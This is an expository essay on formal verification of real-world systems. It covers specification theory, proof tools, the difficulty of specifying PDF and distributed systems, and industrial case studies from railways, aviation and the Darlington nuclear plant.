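# Formal Verification of Real-World Systems: Whether It Scales and What Precision Costs

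## What does it mean to prove that a system meets its specification?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof, checked by a computer, to show that a program, circuit or design behaves as a written specification requires. Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *Formal Proofs, the Fine Print and Side Effects*, list operating-system kernels, encryption software, hardware architectures and distributed systems among the subjects of completed proofs. Supporters value the method because it covers cases that testing misses. Critics have argued since the 1970s that most real systems are too large or too messy to specify exactly, and that the labour costs more than it saves.

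Testing runs a program on chosen inputs, while a proof covers every input that the mathematical model allows. *seL4*, a paper on verifying the operating-system kernel of that name, gives the example of a small C program that takes two whole numbers, x and y. If x is less than y, it computes x divided by y; otherwise it computes y divided by x. Two tests, one with x = 4 and y = 2 and one with x = 8 and y = 16, run every line and take both branches without error. Yet the program divides by zero when x = 0 and y = −1, and again when x = −1 and y = 0. The paper counts these two faults, but the program also fails when x is the most negative integer the machine can hold and y is −1, because the quotient is too large to store. An attempt to prove that the division always succeeds will get stuck on each of these cases, because the proof has to show that the divisor is never zero and that the result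 always fits.

### Requirement, specification and environment

Michael Jackson, a British software consultant, and Pamela Zave of AT&T Bell Laboratories worked out the vocabulary that makes "meets its specification" exact. A *requirement* is what people want to be true in the world once the system is running. A *specification* describes how the system must behave at its boundary, where it senses and acts. It is formal if its language has an exact mathematical meaning. The *implementation* is the code or circuit that should satisfy the specification. *Environment assumptions* are statements about hardware, users or surroundings that a proof takes as given.

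*Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) applies these ideas to software that controls the lock on a coin-operated turnstile at a zoo entrance. The zoo wants no one to enter without paying, so the requirement is that entries never outnumber coins. Payments and entries need not alternate, since a teacher may want to pay for a whole class first. No program can guarantee this requirement by itself. The computer receives a signal when a visitor inserts a coin or pushes the barrier, and it can send a signal to lock or unlock the turnstile, but it has no sensor for the entry itself and cannot make anybody pay.

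Facts about the turnstile fill the gap. A visitor must push the barrier before entering, and the next visitor cannot push until the first is through, so entries never outnumber pushes. The software can therefore prevent unpaid entry by keeping pushes from outnumbering coins. It can do this because it can count both, and nobody can push a locked barrier. Hydraulic damping leaves at least 750 milliseconds between a push and the entry that follows, and at least 10 more pass before the next push. So when a push uses up the last coin, the software has 760 milliseconds to lock the barrier. Jackson and Zave prefer a machine that uses some of this time, because another coin may make locking unnecessary. They also require the software to unlock the barrier within 250 milliseconds of payment, to meet the zoo's other requirement that people who have paid can get in.

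Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, writes the relation in one line, with E for the environment assumptions, S for the specification and R for the requirement. With the implementation added, the case for a system has two parts:

> The implementation satisfies S.
>
> E, S ⊢ R

The symbol ⊢ means that R follows logically from E and S, without further knowledge of the world. Most formal verification is a proof of the upper line. The lower line can also be proved formally if someone writes E and R in mathematical form, but checking whether E is true requires measurement. If the damping wears out, the next visitor might be able to push after 400 milliseconds, while the software may still lock the barrier at 700, as the specification permits. The visitor would then enter the zoo without paying, even though both proofs remain valid.

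Some requirements cannot be satisfied by any specification. Jackson imagines a lift whose owner wants it to cancel a passenger's request if that passenger gets out early. Ordinary lift equipment cannot detect which passenger pressed which button, so no software can meet this requirement unless the owner installs different equipment.

Anyone who relies on a proof also relies on its *trusted base*, which is everything that must be right for the proof to mean what it appears to mean. This includes the specification, the model of the hardware and the program that checks the proof. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the kernel's trusted base, which includes about 340 lines of assembly code on one type of processor, some 1,200 lines of start-up code and the correct working of the hardware. The kernel's developers consider an error in the proof checker much less likely than a problem with these.

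### A specification for sorting

A specification can go wrong even for a sorting program. Suppose it requires only that the output list be in order. There is a short, valid proof that a program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets this specification, since an empty list has no two elements out of order.

The repair is to add that the output must have the same elements as the input. Even that needs care. If "the same elements" means only that each value in one list appears somewhere in the other, a program may turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3. Each value has to appear equally often in both lists, which makes one list a *permutation* of the other. For an input list a and an output list b, the specification becomes:

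> b[i] ≤ b[j] whenever i < j
>
> count(v, b) = count(v, a) for every value v

The course notes *Week 9* express the same specification in the language Lean and treat order and permutation as independent conditions. The permutation condition alone would not be enough either, because a program that returns its input unchanged satisfies it.

For a list of numbers, these two lines leave exactly one correct output, but for records there can be several. UT Austin's *specifications for a sorting program* orders records by a key and allows two records with equal keys to appear in either order. A clerk who sorts an alphabetical staff list by department may expect the names to stay alphabetical within each department, but a provably correct program may jumble them. A proof alone cannot settle whether the clerk cares. Finding out is part of *validation*, which is checking that a specification describes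 what people want.

### How the tools work

People write proofs in a proof assistant, such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, and the program checks every step. The user states a theorem, for instance that a sorting program always returns an ordered list, and this becomes the first goal. The user then enters a command, or *tactic*, that replaces the goal with simpler ones. Induction on the length of the list leaves two goals, one for the empty list and one for a list with one element more than a list already dealt with. The second will probably need a *lemma*, an auxiliary theorem, such as that inserting a number at its proper place in an ordered list keeps the list ordered. The proof succeeds when no goals remain, and anyone can then reproduce it by replaying the tactics, as *Agentic Verification of Software Systems* (2025) explains. Proof assistants can handle very general properties, including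 properties of systems with infinitely many states, but a person or, more recently, a language model has to supply the ideas of the proof.

Automatic program verifiers such as Dafny, Verus and Frama-C work from annotations in the program text. The user gives each function a precondition, which callers must guarantee, and a postcondition, which the function must guarantee. Each loop needs an *invariant*, a statement that is true before the first pass and after every pass. For a simple sorting loop, it might be that the first i elements are in order. The tool turns the program and annotations into logical formulas, called *proof obligations*, which a solver tries to prove automatically. When the solver fails, the user has to work out why. The code may be wrong, the invariant may be too weak, or the formula may be true but too hard for the solver to prove. *A New Interaction Concept for Interactive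 and Autoactive Program Verification* (2026) describes this diagnosis as a regular part of the verification engineer's job. Diagnosis can be difficult, and *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (2025), a survey of users in industry and universities, recommends detailed logs and interactive views of the proof obligations so that engineers can follow what the verifier is doing.

A model checker automatically explores the reachable states of a model, looking for one that violates a given property, so the user doesn't have to write a proof. The model is often a simplified description of a design. *Model of Jackson-Zave Turnstile Example* (Siegel, 2024) models the zoo in Alloy, a modelling language with an automatic analyser. The model has fixed sets of people and coins, and it tracks who has pushed, who has entered and which coins are in the machine. With three people and three coins, for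 example, a tool can try the possible orders of events, and if one lets a visitor in free, it prints that sequence step by step. The user must write the model, judge whether the real system resembles it, and keep it small, because the number of states multiplies with each added component.

Static analysis examines code without running it, usually to find particular classes of error. Many analysers replace exact values with approximations. A tool may record only that a variable lies between 0 and 9, which is enough to show that it is a safe index into an array of ten elements. The user does little work beforehand but must later sort through the alarms, since a coarse approximation produces warnings about correct code. Some analysers are guaranteed to report every error of the kind they target, while others look for likely mistakes without proving anything. Engineers often choose *partial methods*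 like these, which take less work than a full proof but prove only limited properties, or check a design instead of the code.

### Functional correctness and narrower properties

*Functional correctness* is the property that a program does everything its full specification requires and nothing it forbids. The seL4 kernel is the usual example of a system with such a proof. A much narrower property is that a program never writes outside its own memory. This can be stated without knowing what the program is for, so *AI for Program Verification* (Cadar and Roychoudhury, 2025) classes the absence of memory errors as an implicit specification. The empty-list sorter could pass such a check.

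A proof that a C program is functionally correct normally also shows that it is memory safe. A write to the wrong place could change the program's behaviour in ways that no specification predicts, so the proof has to rule such writes out. Memory safety doesn't imply functional correctness, but narrow properties like it are still worth proving. Out-of-bounds writes are a classic way for attackers to inject code, and the same property applies to millions of programs without anyone writing a new specification. Functional correctness also doesn't cover everything a user might care about. If a specification doesn't cover timing, a program can fully satisfy it and still leak a password through how long it takes to answer.

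### What a proof leaves open

Two gaps remain after any proof. One is between what people intend and what the specification requires. In *No Silver Bullet*, Brooks (1987) expected verification to be very important for things like secure operating-system kernels. But he wrote that even a perfect proof establishes only that a program meets its specification, and that the hardest part of the work is arriving at a complete and consistent specification. He thought clients could not specify a modern software product exactly before they had tried some versions of it. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) had already argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that because the requirement is informal and the program is formal, a person must at some stage move from one to the other, and that this step cannot itself be formal.

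This is right, but unverified software has the same gap, and a reader can judge two lines about ordered lists more reliably than a page of sorting code. A proof lets the reader trust the specification instead of the code. That helps when the specification is easier to check, but not much when it is as long and strange as the program. The seL4 developers still test verified code, partly to confirm that the kernel's interface is what they intended.

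The other gap lies between the model and the world. Every formal term has to refer to something, and Jackson shows how easily people can be unclear or wrong about what that is. Airline staff use the word "flight" all day, for example, yet it can be unclear whether a cancelled flight counts as one, or whether a flight counts as one or two when different planes fly its two legs. He advises developers to start with terms for things that people can recognise reliably, such as a particular plane taking off at a particular time, and to define the rest from those. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a light on the control panel indicated that a valve was shut when it was open, because the light showed only whether current was flowing in the electromagnet that moved the valve. Jackson counts this among the causes of the accident.

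Hardware models can fail in the same way. Most assume that a memory cell changes only when the processor writes to it, but a *row-hammer* attack breaks that assumption by repeatedly accessing neighbouring cells until bits flip. Murray and van Oorschot point out that such an attack on a verified system would not refute the proof, because the proof was only about the model. They still see the proof as useful in practice, because someone assessing the system's security can set aside large parts of the code and spend the time on the assumptions.

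### Two senses of scale

Saying that formal verification "scales" can mean either that proofs extend to larger code or that they extend to less tidy subject matter, where the specification itself is long, unstable or hard to agree on.

De Millo and his colleagues drew this distinction when they attacked what they called the scaling-up argument. They accepted that verifiers would manage more and more complicated algorithms, but denied that production software is just a large number of algorithms put together. They compared the argument to expecting that looking after one sleeping child for an hour would scale up to raising a family of ten. They wrote that an algorithm's specification is short and general and may stay the same for centuries, whereas a real system's specification is often about as big as the system, full of peculiarities, and liable to change from day to day.

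"Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" claimed that it was impossible to verify any system large and flexible enough for a real-world task. The verification of the seL4 kernel, with 8,700 lines of C, has since disproved this. But seL4's designers could decide what the kernel should do, and they shaped it with the proof in mind. The paper's extreme case was the payroll of the French National Railroad, which needed more than 3,000 pay rates, including one for uphill and one for downhill. A better proof tool could show that a program applies all of those rates as written, but someone at the railway would still have to say whether they were the right ones.

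## Which systems can be specified precisely, and which resist it?

Most systems fall somewhere between the seL4 kernel and the French railway's payroll. *Specifications Don't Exist*, by Mike Dodds of the American software company Galois, offers a rule of thumb for judging where. Dodds, who has planned many verification projects for Galois' clients, distinguishes difficult tasks from merely expensive ones. He thinks that with enough money, mathematicians could verify GCC, a very widely used compiler, because a verified compiler, Xavier Leroy's CompCert, already exists. They could not verify the Chrome browser, because nobody has formally stated what a web browser is supposed to do.

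Dodds says the most useful formal specifications are often mathematically clean, easy to reason about, encapsulated, broadly agreed upon and stable under change. Compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers (programs that read data in a particular format) and microkernels (very small operating-system kernels such as seL4) have specifications like this, and they are also the success stories of formal verification. Dodds thinks these systems are a tiny and unrepresentative niche.

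### The five criteria

A specification is mathematically clean if it can be written with a few fairly simple mathematical notions. A cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, clearly has a clean specification because it is defined as a fixed series of operations on bits. A web browser does not, because its real top-level specification might be a set of user stories (short accounts of what somebody wants to do with it), which are very hard to put into logic.

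A good specification also lets people understand a system without studying it. A compiler's specification is roughly that the machine code does only what the source program allows, so a programmer who trusts the compiler can think about the source and ignore the machine code. Some of Dodds's clients, by contrast, have given him 7,000 pages of requirements in semi-structured prose. Someone could perhaps translate all of that into logic, but the result would probably be as hard to understand as the system itself.

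Encapsulation means a clear boundary between the system and everything else. Programs use a microkernel through a short list of system calls, and the specification describes what each call does. The boundary is harder to draw for a cloud business made of many small services that call one another. Chechik, Kang and colleagues' *Specification Engineering* reports on a September 2025 seminar at which Michael Whalen of Amazon described specifications that span several such services as a grand challenge. Each service may have a tidy interface, but the properties customers care about can depend on many services.

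The designers and users of a system must also agree that the specification describes what they want. WebAssembly, a low-level language that all major browsers can run, meets this condition because its official standard includes a formal definition. The document format PDF does not, and researchers took several years to establish why.

The last criterion is that the specification stays stable as the system changes. Compiler developers can add an optimisation without changing the specification, since compiled programs must still behave as their source code requires. Many of Dodds's clients have systems that don't meet this criterion. When his team reported that a system did not do what its specification implied, a typical answer was that the developers had changed that six months earlier.

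Whether a system passes is often a matter of degree, and experts disagree about what counts as a specification. Some participants at the 2025 seminar reserved the word for descriptions of expected behaviour, while others thought that nearly everything developers produce, including the code, could be one. They gave up on defining the term and listed desirable properties instead. Several of these, such as precision and comprehensibility, resemble Dodds's criteria.

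### PDF: a format without an agreed boundary

A parser is only as easy to specify as the format it reads. In 2018 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, began a programme called SafeDocs to make documents safer to open, with PDF as its main test case. It did so because an earlier programme had found that parsers account for a significant share of software vulnerabilities, according to DARPA's *SafeDocuments (SafeDocs) Program* (2025). PDF has an international standard, an industry association that maintains it and about 60 viewers. Even so, the PDF Association's *DARPA's SafeDocs initiative* describes a plan that began with working out what syntax programs accept in practice, including common errors that they are designed to tolerate. Researchers would then look for a simpler subset that kept the format's essential functions, and build tools for making verified parsers.

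Galois spent several years on the project and created a language for it called DaeDaLus. An author writes the rules of a format in DaeDaLus, and a tool generates a parser from them. Common notations for grammars are too weak for PDF, because one part of a file can determine how a program must read a later part. A DaeDaLus definition always determines whether a given file belongs to the format, but the author may still have chosen the wrong rules.

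Galois' *Room for Disagreement* describes how this work uncovered a gap that had been in PDF since its first version in 1993. A small image inside a page has a list of named values, such as its width, which can be labeled either "Width" or "W". The standard had no rule for an image that contains both, with different values. While writing the definition in DaeDaLus, the team noticed that they were describing the same value twice under two names. They wanted to merge the two entries, so they asked the PDF Association about it. They also made a test file with eight images that would all look the same in any viewer that always preferred the abbreviation. Six prominent viewers displayed the file in different ways.

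Sensible repairs included banning files that contain both names, using the last value, or always preferring one form. The association's working group decided that the abbreviation takes precedence. This rule did not allow the simplification Galois had hoped for, but Galois thinks the best change to a standard is often one that is simple to state and close to what existing software already does.

The larger trouble with PDF comes from malformed files. People who cannot open a document tend to blame the viewer rather than the program that made the file, so every viewer tries to repair malformed files. A PDF normally contains a table that gives the position of each object in the file. Endignoux and Levillain (2017) point out in *caradoc* that the standard itself allows a reader to rebuild a damaged table by scanning the file for objects. If someone has edited a page and the software added the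 new version at the end of the file, the scan may find both versions. One viewer might keep the first and another the last, and two people opening the same file would then see different pages.

Endignoux and Levillain ran their own strict checker on 10,000 PDFs found through random web searches. In strict mode, it could read only 1,465 of them, and 457 passed every check. Some of the rejected files may have been valid, since strict mode also rejects legal features such as encryption. When the checker tidied up the files before checking them, 1,891 passed, and many of the rest failed only because the developers had not yet transcribed all of the standard's object types. They found that work laborious, partly because the standard's wording is sometimes ambiguous.

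Checking whether a viewer opens the file doesn't settle the matter either. In *Looking for non-compliant documents using error messages from multiple parsers*, Robinson (2020) notes that both parsers and format specifications contain bugs, so a parser may reject a valid file or accept an invalid one. He proposed a statistical test that compares error messages from many parsers and does not rely directly on a formal specification, but it needs sample files already sorted into good and bad. The team that evaluated SafeDocs later prepared such a collection, with 100,001 files of each kind. According to *Statistical detection of format dialects using the weighted Dowker complex* (2022), the team counted a file as good if it was valid or if they could correct it unambiguously, so even these experts' definition of a good PDF included some broken files.

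Dodds writes that the formal specification Galois produced was "non-descriptive", because it differed from what real PDF readers do, and "non-normative", because it did not capture what its authors thought PDF readers should do. It could hardly have described real PDF readers, since they contradict one another. Setting a norm would require deciding which malformed files to accept and how to repair them. Strict rules would reject documents that people open every day, while lenient rules would require choosing some PDF readers' repairs over others'. Dodds writes that most files in a large collection of PDFs are neither clearly good nor clearly bad.

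SafeDocs still produced useful results. DARPA (2023) reports that participants filed 117 edits to remove ambiguities from the 1,000-page standard, which refers to more than 70 other documents, and that the international standards body had resolved and approved 88 of the edits. Participants also built the Arlington PDF Model, a machine-readable description of all the objects the standard formally defines and how they relate. *SafeDocs latest research into securing PDF* (Wyatt, 2021) describes changes to the standard that followed from the model, some to correct errors and others to match common practice. *Daedalus* (Diatchki, Dodds and colleagues) reports that red-teamers, who attack software to test it, found defects in every PDF parser they tried except the one written in DaeDaLus. A parser can therefore be safe to use even if nobody agrees that it accepts exactly the right files.

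### Other practical barriers

Most organisations have too many informal specifications. Dodds's examples include design documents, manuals, slide decks, tests, code comments, regulations and the team's habits. Each covers part of the system, and they contradict one another. For an old system, the program itself may be the specification, so any change counts as an error. When Dodds's team finds a contradiction, the client often replies that it doesn't matter. The client may well be right, but in that case the document did not state what the system must do, and a proof based on it would have proved the wrong thing.

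Sometimes no document covers a case because nobody has thought about it. Dodds describes writing a formal specification with clients and asking whether it should allow some behaviour, which they don't know. When he explains that allowing it means permitting something else too, they don't know about that either, and ask how long the process will take. Engineers can build and maintain a system without answering such questions, because an informal specification can leave them open. The image with two widths went unnoticed for decades in a format with about 60 viewers.

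A specification is also shorter and easier to check when it leaves out details that don't matter to the customer. *A sufficiently comprehensive spec is not (necessarily) code* discusses a customer who wants a web page that converts miles to kilometres. The programmer could multiply by 1.6, 1.61 or 1.609, and if the customer is happy with any of these, the specification need not fix the number. But developers may want to generate code from the specification or prove that existing code matches it. *What if the spec doesn't match the code?* warns that specifications fit for this purpose are much harder to write, because they have to include more of the program's detail. Without generated code or a proof, the specification and the code can diverge.

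This happened to Category Labs, which develops the Monad blockchain. Monad gains speed by accepting transactions before it has finished running earlier ones, so it has to use slightly old balances to check whether a sender can pay the fee. To make this safe, the design reserves 10 units of Monad's currency in each account for fees. In 2025 the company proved that, in a model of this design, the sender of every accepted transaction can pay its fee. The program that developers wrote afterwards still had a bug, and a computer on the test network crashed when it reached a transaction whose sender could not pay the fee.

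The bug came from two features that different developers had written at the same time. Monad runs many transactions in parallel and records which balances each one reads, so that it can repeat a transaction if one of those balances turns out to be out of date. If a transaction only needed an account to contain at least a certain amount, one feature recorded that minimum instead of the exact balance, which avoided needless repeats. The code for the fee reserve needed the exact balance but did not record this properly, so it could use an old balance without triggering a repeat. Category Labs blames poor documentation of the change and thinks a proof about the code would have caught the bug. Features that are easy to specify separately can be much harder to specify together, because any pair of them may interact.

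Requirements also change, and they conflict with one another from the start. Brooker (2026) advises developers to extend the specification as the software grows rather than write it all in advance, and to leave conflicts and trade-offs to experienced people. This is sensible for most software, but it makes proof more work. A programmer may need an hour to add a customer's new exception to a rule, while the verifier may have to restate the rule and repair every proof that relied on it.

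Finally, many requirements contain words whose meaning depends on judgement. *Robustness and strict=False*, a documentation page for the PDF-reading library PyPDF2, explains that in lenient mode the library tries to "do something reasonable" with a broken file. As an analogy, it shows a line of broken code that a reader could repair in two ways, each with a different meaning. A program may also need to recognise a pedestrian in a camera image, a requirement that is even harder to define (a later section covers the physical world).

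Words like these can sometimes be made partly precise. Category Labs wanted its fee rule to be "user-friendly", which has no general definition. But an internal review had found that Monad was cancelling some transactions unnecessarily, and the company turned that complaint into an exact property: Monad should cancel a transaction only if letting it through could leave some later, already acceptable transaction unable to pay its fee. Another complaint, that an untrusted account could make someone else's whole transaction fail, suggested a second property. In both cases the company knew what to specify only after noticing the problem. Even after years of additions, a list of such properties can still omit something that users would call unfriendly.

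### Messy things that people have formalised

Most language standards define a language's grammar formally but explain the meaning of its programs in prose. WebAssembly's designers instead wrote the formal rules first and then translated them into prose by hand, according to *SpecTec has been adopted* (Rossberg, 2025), and both versions belong to the official standard. The rules made it possible to state and prove that a running WebAssembly program never has undefined behaviour. *Two Mechanisations of WebAssembly 1.0* (Watt, Rao et al.) reports that Watt found bugs in the 2017 draft when he put it into the proof assistant Isabelle, and the designers fixed them before publication.

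Keeping WebAssembly precisely specified takes continual work because the language keeps growing. *Wasm SpecTec* (2023) reports that the community requires a formal specification, a matching prose description, an implementation in the official interpreter and a set of tests for each new feature. Researchers who maintain the machine-checked proofs must then translate the formal rules again for their proof assistants. They have struggled to keep up, and in March 2025 their proofs covered most of version 2.0 but not many of the features added since.

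The same month, the community voted to adopt SpecTec, a language for writing the standard's rules. Authors write the rules once, and a program generates the formulas, the prose and definitions for the proof assistant Rocq. SpecTec can also execute the rules. *Bringing the WebAssembly Standard up to Speed with SpecTec* (2024) evaluated a version of SpecTec that passed all the applicable official tests. SpecTec's developers found ten errors in five proposals that were ready for inclusion in the standard. Rossberg adds that they had found numerous bugs in the handwritten prose.

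WebAssembly is strong evidence that an industrial standard can be formal, but weaker evidence that a messy existing system can be formalised. Its designers had a formal definition before millions of programs depended on the language, so they could change a feature if its rules came out ugly. Rossberg counts this as a benefit, since a feature that needs many special cases in its definition is often badly designed. PDF's maintainers inherited decades of documents, and they cannot remove an awkward feature without making some of them unreadable.

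Some cases are closer to PDF. C was in wide use long before CompCert, a compiler whose proof required a formal definition of a large part of the language. Pamela Zave has built a general formal model of how computer networks are structured, and at the 2025 seminar she said that 62 per cent of the model's text exists only to validate it. The Arlington model covers PDF itself, an old and untidy standard, but it describes only the objects in a file and their relations, not what a viewer should do with a broken file.

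Writing a formal specification can expose mistakes in a design even if nobody uses the specification for a proof. Category Labs found such a mistake in its fee rule for Monad while building a formal model, before anyone had written the program. In the original design, Monad checked at the end of each transaction that the sender had not dipped into the reserve. But a transaction that Bob sends can run code that empties Alice's account, and if Monad has already accepted a transaction from Alice, she can no longer pay for it. The company changed the rule to check other affected accounts too. Later work on the proof led to a simpler design whose definitions and proofs were less than half as long, but the pre-launch audits were over by then, and the company did not adopt it.

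### Impossible, or not worth the effort?

Dodds writes that for most systems there is reason to believe that "no precise and coherent specification can be written". Taken literally, this is too strong, because a browser's source code, together with a definition of its programming language, already describes precisely what the browser does in every case. But that description is useless for verification, since a proof that the browser does what its own code prescribes would show nothing. Dodds's clients lack a description that is simpler than the program and that they would accept as right.

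People could have a precise specification for much of PDF if they were willing to pay for it. The working group settled the question of the two widths after some discussion, and the standards body approved 88 other edits. No theorem prevents them from continuing until every case has an answer. However, much of the burden would fall on people who have no interest in verification, such as software companies that would have to change their viewers and archives whose old files might no longer open. Dodds himself doubts that starting from a rigorous specification would usually be worthwhile. Dubray (2026), in *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?*, similarly says that formal verification is rare in production software because writing and maintaining a model has cost more than it returned.

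As methods improve, more systems can be specified precisely. Dodds concedes in a footnote that compilers and microkernels are natural subjects only with today's specification languages, which took half a century to develop. But better languages will not help much if the people who want a system disagree about what it should do, or have no view, because a formal specification can only record a decision that someone has made.

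Dodds thinks most systems have a core that obeys some formal specification, surrounded by behaviour that nobody has fully specified. Chrome as a whole has no specification, but the WebAssembly language it runs has a formal definition, and so do the hash functions it uses to check that data arrived intact.

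## What happened when safety-critical industries used formal methods?

Emergency braking on a driverless train is far easier to specify than a web browser. In every cycle, the software must calculate where the train is, how fast it is going and whether it can still stop in time. If the train can't, the software must apply the brake. A mistake could kill people, so the company that builds the software has to convince a safety authority that it is safe before the line opens. Railways have used formal methods under these conditions since the 1980s and provide some of the best-documented industrial cases.

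### Driverless trains and the B method

RATP, the public transport operator in Paris, first used formal methods for a speed-protection system that entered service on a suburban line in 1989. *A History of Formal Methods in Railways* (ter Beek, Fantechi and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system's success led RATP to line 14 of the Métro, its first fully automated line, and to the B method, which the French computer scientist Jean-Raymond Abrial had devised. Slides by Atelier B (2021), named after the method's main tool, also point to a failure in Lyon, where an automatic pilot for the metro had budget and schedule problems. RATP, the French railways and a research institute paid for a €3 million programme that strengthened the prototype tool over five years.

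In B, engineers begin with an abstract model that describes what the software must achieve but not how. They then write more detailed models until they reach one that a tool can translate into program code. Suppose the abstract model contains a set of occupied track sections, while the detailed one has a list with a yes or no for each section. The engineers state how the two correspond, in this case that a section is in the set exactly when its entry is "yes". If J(a, c) means that the abstract state a corresponds to the detailed state c, the central proof obligation is:

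> If J(a, c) holds and the detailed model can go from c to c′, then the abstract model can go from a to some a′ such that J(a′, c′) holds.

The program can then do only what the abstract model allows. Lecomte, Deharbe and colleagues add in *Applying a Formal Method in Industry* (2020) that the abstract model has to differ from the algorithm, because otherwise the engineers would prove only that they had copied the algorithm correctly.

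For line 14, the engineers wrote about 115,000 lines of B, which covered functions such as locating trains, supervising their speed and braking. A code generator turned the most detailed models into 86,000 lines of Ada, a programming language common in critical systems. The tool automatically proved more than 90 per cent of the project's 27,800 proof obligations. People had to help with 8.1 per cent, or about 2,250. According to a mailing-list post, *Formal methods scalability, some real-world figures*, this took 7.1 person-months, or around 15 proofs per working day. The 7.1 person-months do not include the time spent writing the models.

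The developers ran no unit tests (tests of small pieces of a program in isolation) on the safety-critical components, only integration and system tests. Lecomte and colleagues write that neither these tests nor the line's operation since October 1998 has revealed a bug in the proved software. This is a vendor's account, since they work for CLEARSY, which develops Atelier B. Harmless faults might also have gone unnoticed. Still, two decades of service on a busy line is good evidence that the braking software has no dangerous fault that occurs often.

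The airport shuttle at Roissy, which opened in 2007, had 43,610 proof obligations, over 50 per cent more than line 14. Only 3.3 per cent needed manual work, so people had about a third fewer proofs to do than on line 14. Such counts depend on what is included. CLEARSY's *Development of SIL4 safety software for the fixed automatisms* gives 62,056 proofs for one type of trackside computer on the shuttle. New York's Canarsie line was harder, because trains with and without the new control system shared the tracks. Slides by Siemens (2007), which developed the system, show about 273,000 lines of B and 82,500 proof obligations. A tool wrote much of the detailed model. ter Beek and colleagues report that the Siemens team first saw the method as an extra burden but concluded that it had cost less overall than conventional development. That saving is an estimate, because Siemens did not also build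 the system conventionally.

Even in these projects, much of the code has no proof. Lecomte and colleagues describe a typical train-protection system with 45,000 lines of detailed B models and 110,000 lines of handwritten code for functions that are not safety-critical.

A proof about the program also does not show that the specified algorithm keeps trains apart. Alstom, another large supplier, had this problem with a trackside computer that calculates a protected stretch of track around each train. Its engineers had proved that the program met its specification, but not that the real train was always inside the protected stretch. With CLEARSY and the University of Düsseldorf, they used Event-B, an extension of B to whole systems, to link the specification to the train's real position. In Jackson and Zave's terms, this is the step from the specification to the requirement.

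CLEARSY did similar work for two subway projects in New York. It had found that a complete model of a signalling system became too long and still left out important details, such as how engineers calculate the distance between a signal and a set of points. So it wrote separate models, each one or two pages long, that captured the argument for safety. The second project took half as much effort because CLEARSY could reuse models from the first.

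### Interlockings and track data

An interlocking controls the signals and points in a station. It must not show a train a green signal until the points on the train's route are locked and no other train can enter that route. Researchers began checking interlockings with model checkers in the 1990s, but the number of states limited them to small stations.

Tools from companies such as Prover Technology and Systerel now use induction instead of visiting every state. The tool shows that the first k states of any run are safe, and that after any k safe states in a row the next one is safe too. Railway engineers enter the track layout and a table of routes, and the tool generates the model and the properties. RATP tried one such tool on line 3bis in 2009, alongside a conventional test campaign, and then adopted it for lines 1, 4, 8 and 12. The French national railway, SNCF, began having its newest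 interlockings verified in 2023, and ter Beek and colleagues describe this work as ongoing in 2026.

Correct software can still do harm if someone gives it the wrong speed limit or the wrong position of a signal. In 2019 a French high-speed train took a set of points at 165 km/h where the limit was 100. Lecomte and Germain (2026), in *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language*, report that investigators then recommended tools for verification, testing and formal proof when assessing how railways validate such data. The rules are often simple. One concerns balises, which are transponders on the track that send information to passing trains:

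> For any two balises b₁ and b₂ of the same group on the same stretch of track, |position(b₁) − position(b₂)| ≥ 5 metres.

A metro line may have 100,000 items of data and 1,000 rules, some of them ten pages long. Engineers used to check the data against the rules by hand, which usually took more than six months, and the data kept changing in the meantime. Lecomte and colleagues say that a solver needs only minutes once people have formalised the rules. When Siemens first tried a solver called ProB on data with three deliberate errors, ProB found four errors. Formal data checking has since become standard practice in railway projects worldwide, according to ter Beek and colleagues. Suppliers can adopt it easily because they don't have to change how they write software.

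CLEARSY is now using the language model Claude to draft rules for the European train control system, and engineers review every draft. Lecomte and Germain extracted 147 rules from the system's specifications, but only 43 can be checked from a description of the track alone. The rest depend on other things, such as how the computer on the train behaves. Lecomte and Germain had formalised 22 of the 43, along with 60 engineering rules of their own. They applied 42 of these 82 rules to a test file with deliberate errors. The tool found violations of seven rules, all of them intended, and no violations of 28. The other seven rules had nothing in the file to check, which the tool reports separately so that nobody mistakes it for a pass.

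### Aviation: proof instead of some tests

Aviation authorities judge airborne software by a guidance document called DO-178C. Developers normally have to test every requirement and measure how much of the code the tests exercise. DO-333, a supplement published with DO-178C in 2011, lets them replace some tests with proof. They must justify their method's assumptions and show that it never reports a false property as true.

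A proof does not run the program, so it does not measure how much of the code has been exercised. Developers have to show in other ways that they have covered each requirement, that the set of requirements is complete, and that the program contains no unintended data flows or unnecessary code. They still need some tests on the real computer, because a proof about source code does not cover the hardware.

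Airbus used proof before the supplement existed. *Lessons from 20 Years of Industrial Formal Methods* reports that Airbus proved properties of significant parts of the A380's flight control and guidance unit with Caveat, an early tool for *unit proof*. In unit proof, an engineer uses a tool to prove that a single function satisfies its postcondition whenever its precondition holds, and can then leave out the function's unit tests.

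Airbus also uses Astrée, a static analyser that researchers at the École normale supérieure in Paris developed to prove that a program has no run-time errors, such as division by zero. In 2003 Astrée proved this for the 132,000 lines of C in the A340's primary flight control software, with no false alarms. The researchers had tailored it to this family of programs, which avoids recursion and other features that are hard to analyse. Astrée would have produced many more warnings on ordinary C code.

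According to the programme of a 2024 industry day (ETAPS, 2024), which lists a talk by Airbus engineer David Delmas, Astrée, Frama-C and the analyser Fluctuat are in current use for verifying safety-critical avionics. *Software is Infrastructure* (Bernardi, Francalanza et al., 2025) reports that the verified compiler CompCert let Airbus improve the worst-case running time of some of its software by 12 per cent. Engineers often switch off a compiler's optimisations in critical software, because a mistake in them could introduce errors into a program whose source code is correct. With a verified compiler, they can safely switch some of them on.

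### A reactor, a secure door, a helicopter and a chip

Each reactor at the Darlington nuclear power station in Ontario has two independent shutdown systems, and the utility, Ontario Hydro, used software to determine when to trigger them. In the late 1980s, after the programs were finished, the Canadian regulator was not convinced that they were safe and required a mathematical check before it would license the station. One group of engineers wrote the requirements as tables that gave the correct output for every combination of conditions. Another group studied the code and wrote tables of what it did, and a third showed that the two sets of tables agreed.

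The engineers did this by hand, so it was not formal verification in the sense used here. The review delayed a station that was nearly ready to run, so its cost included idle plant as well as the engineers' time. The regulator eventually accepted the software but considered it too hard to maintain. Ontario Hydro later had it redesigned, this time starting from the tables.

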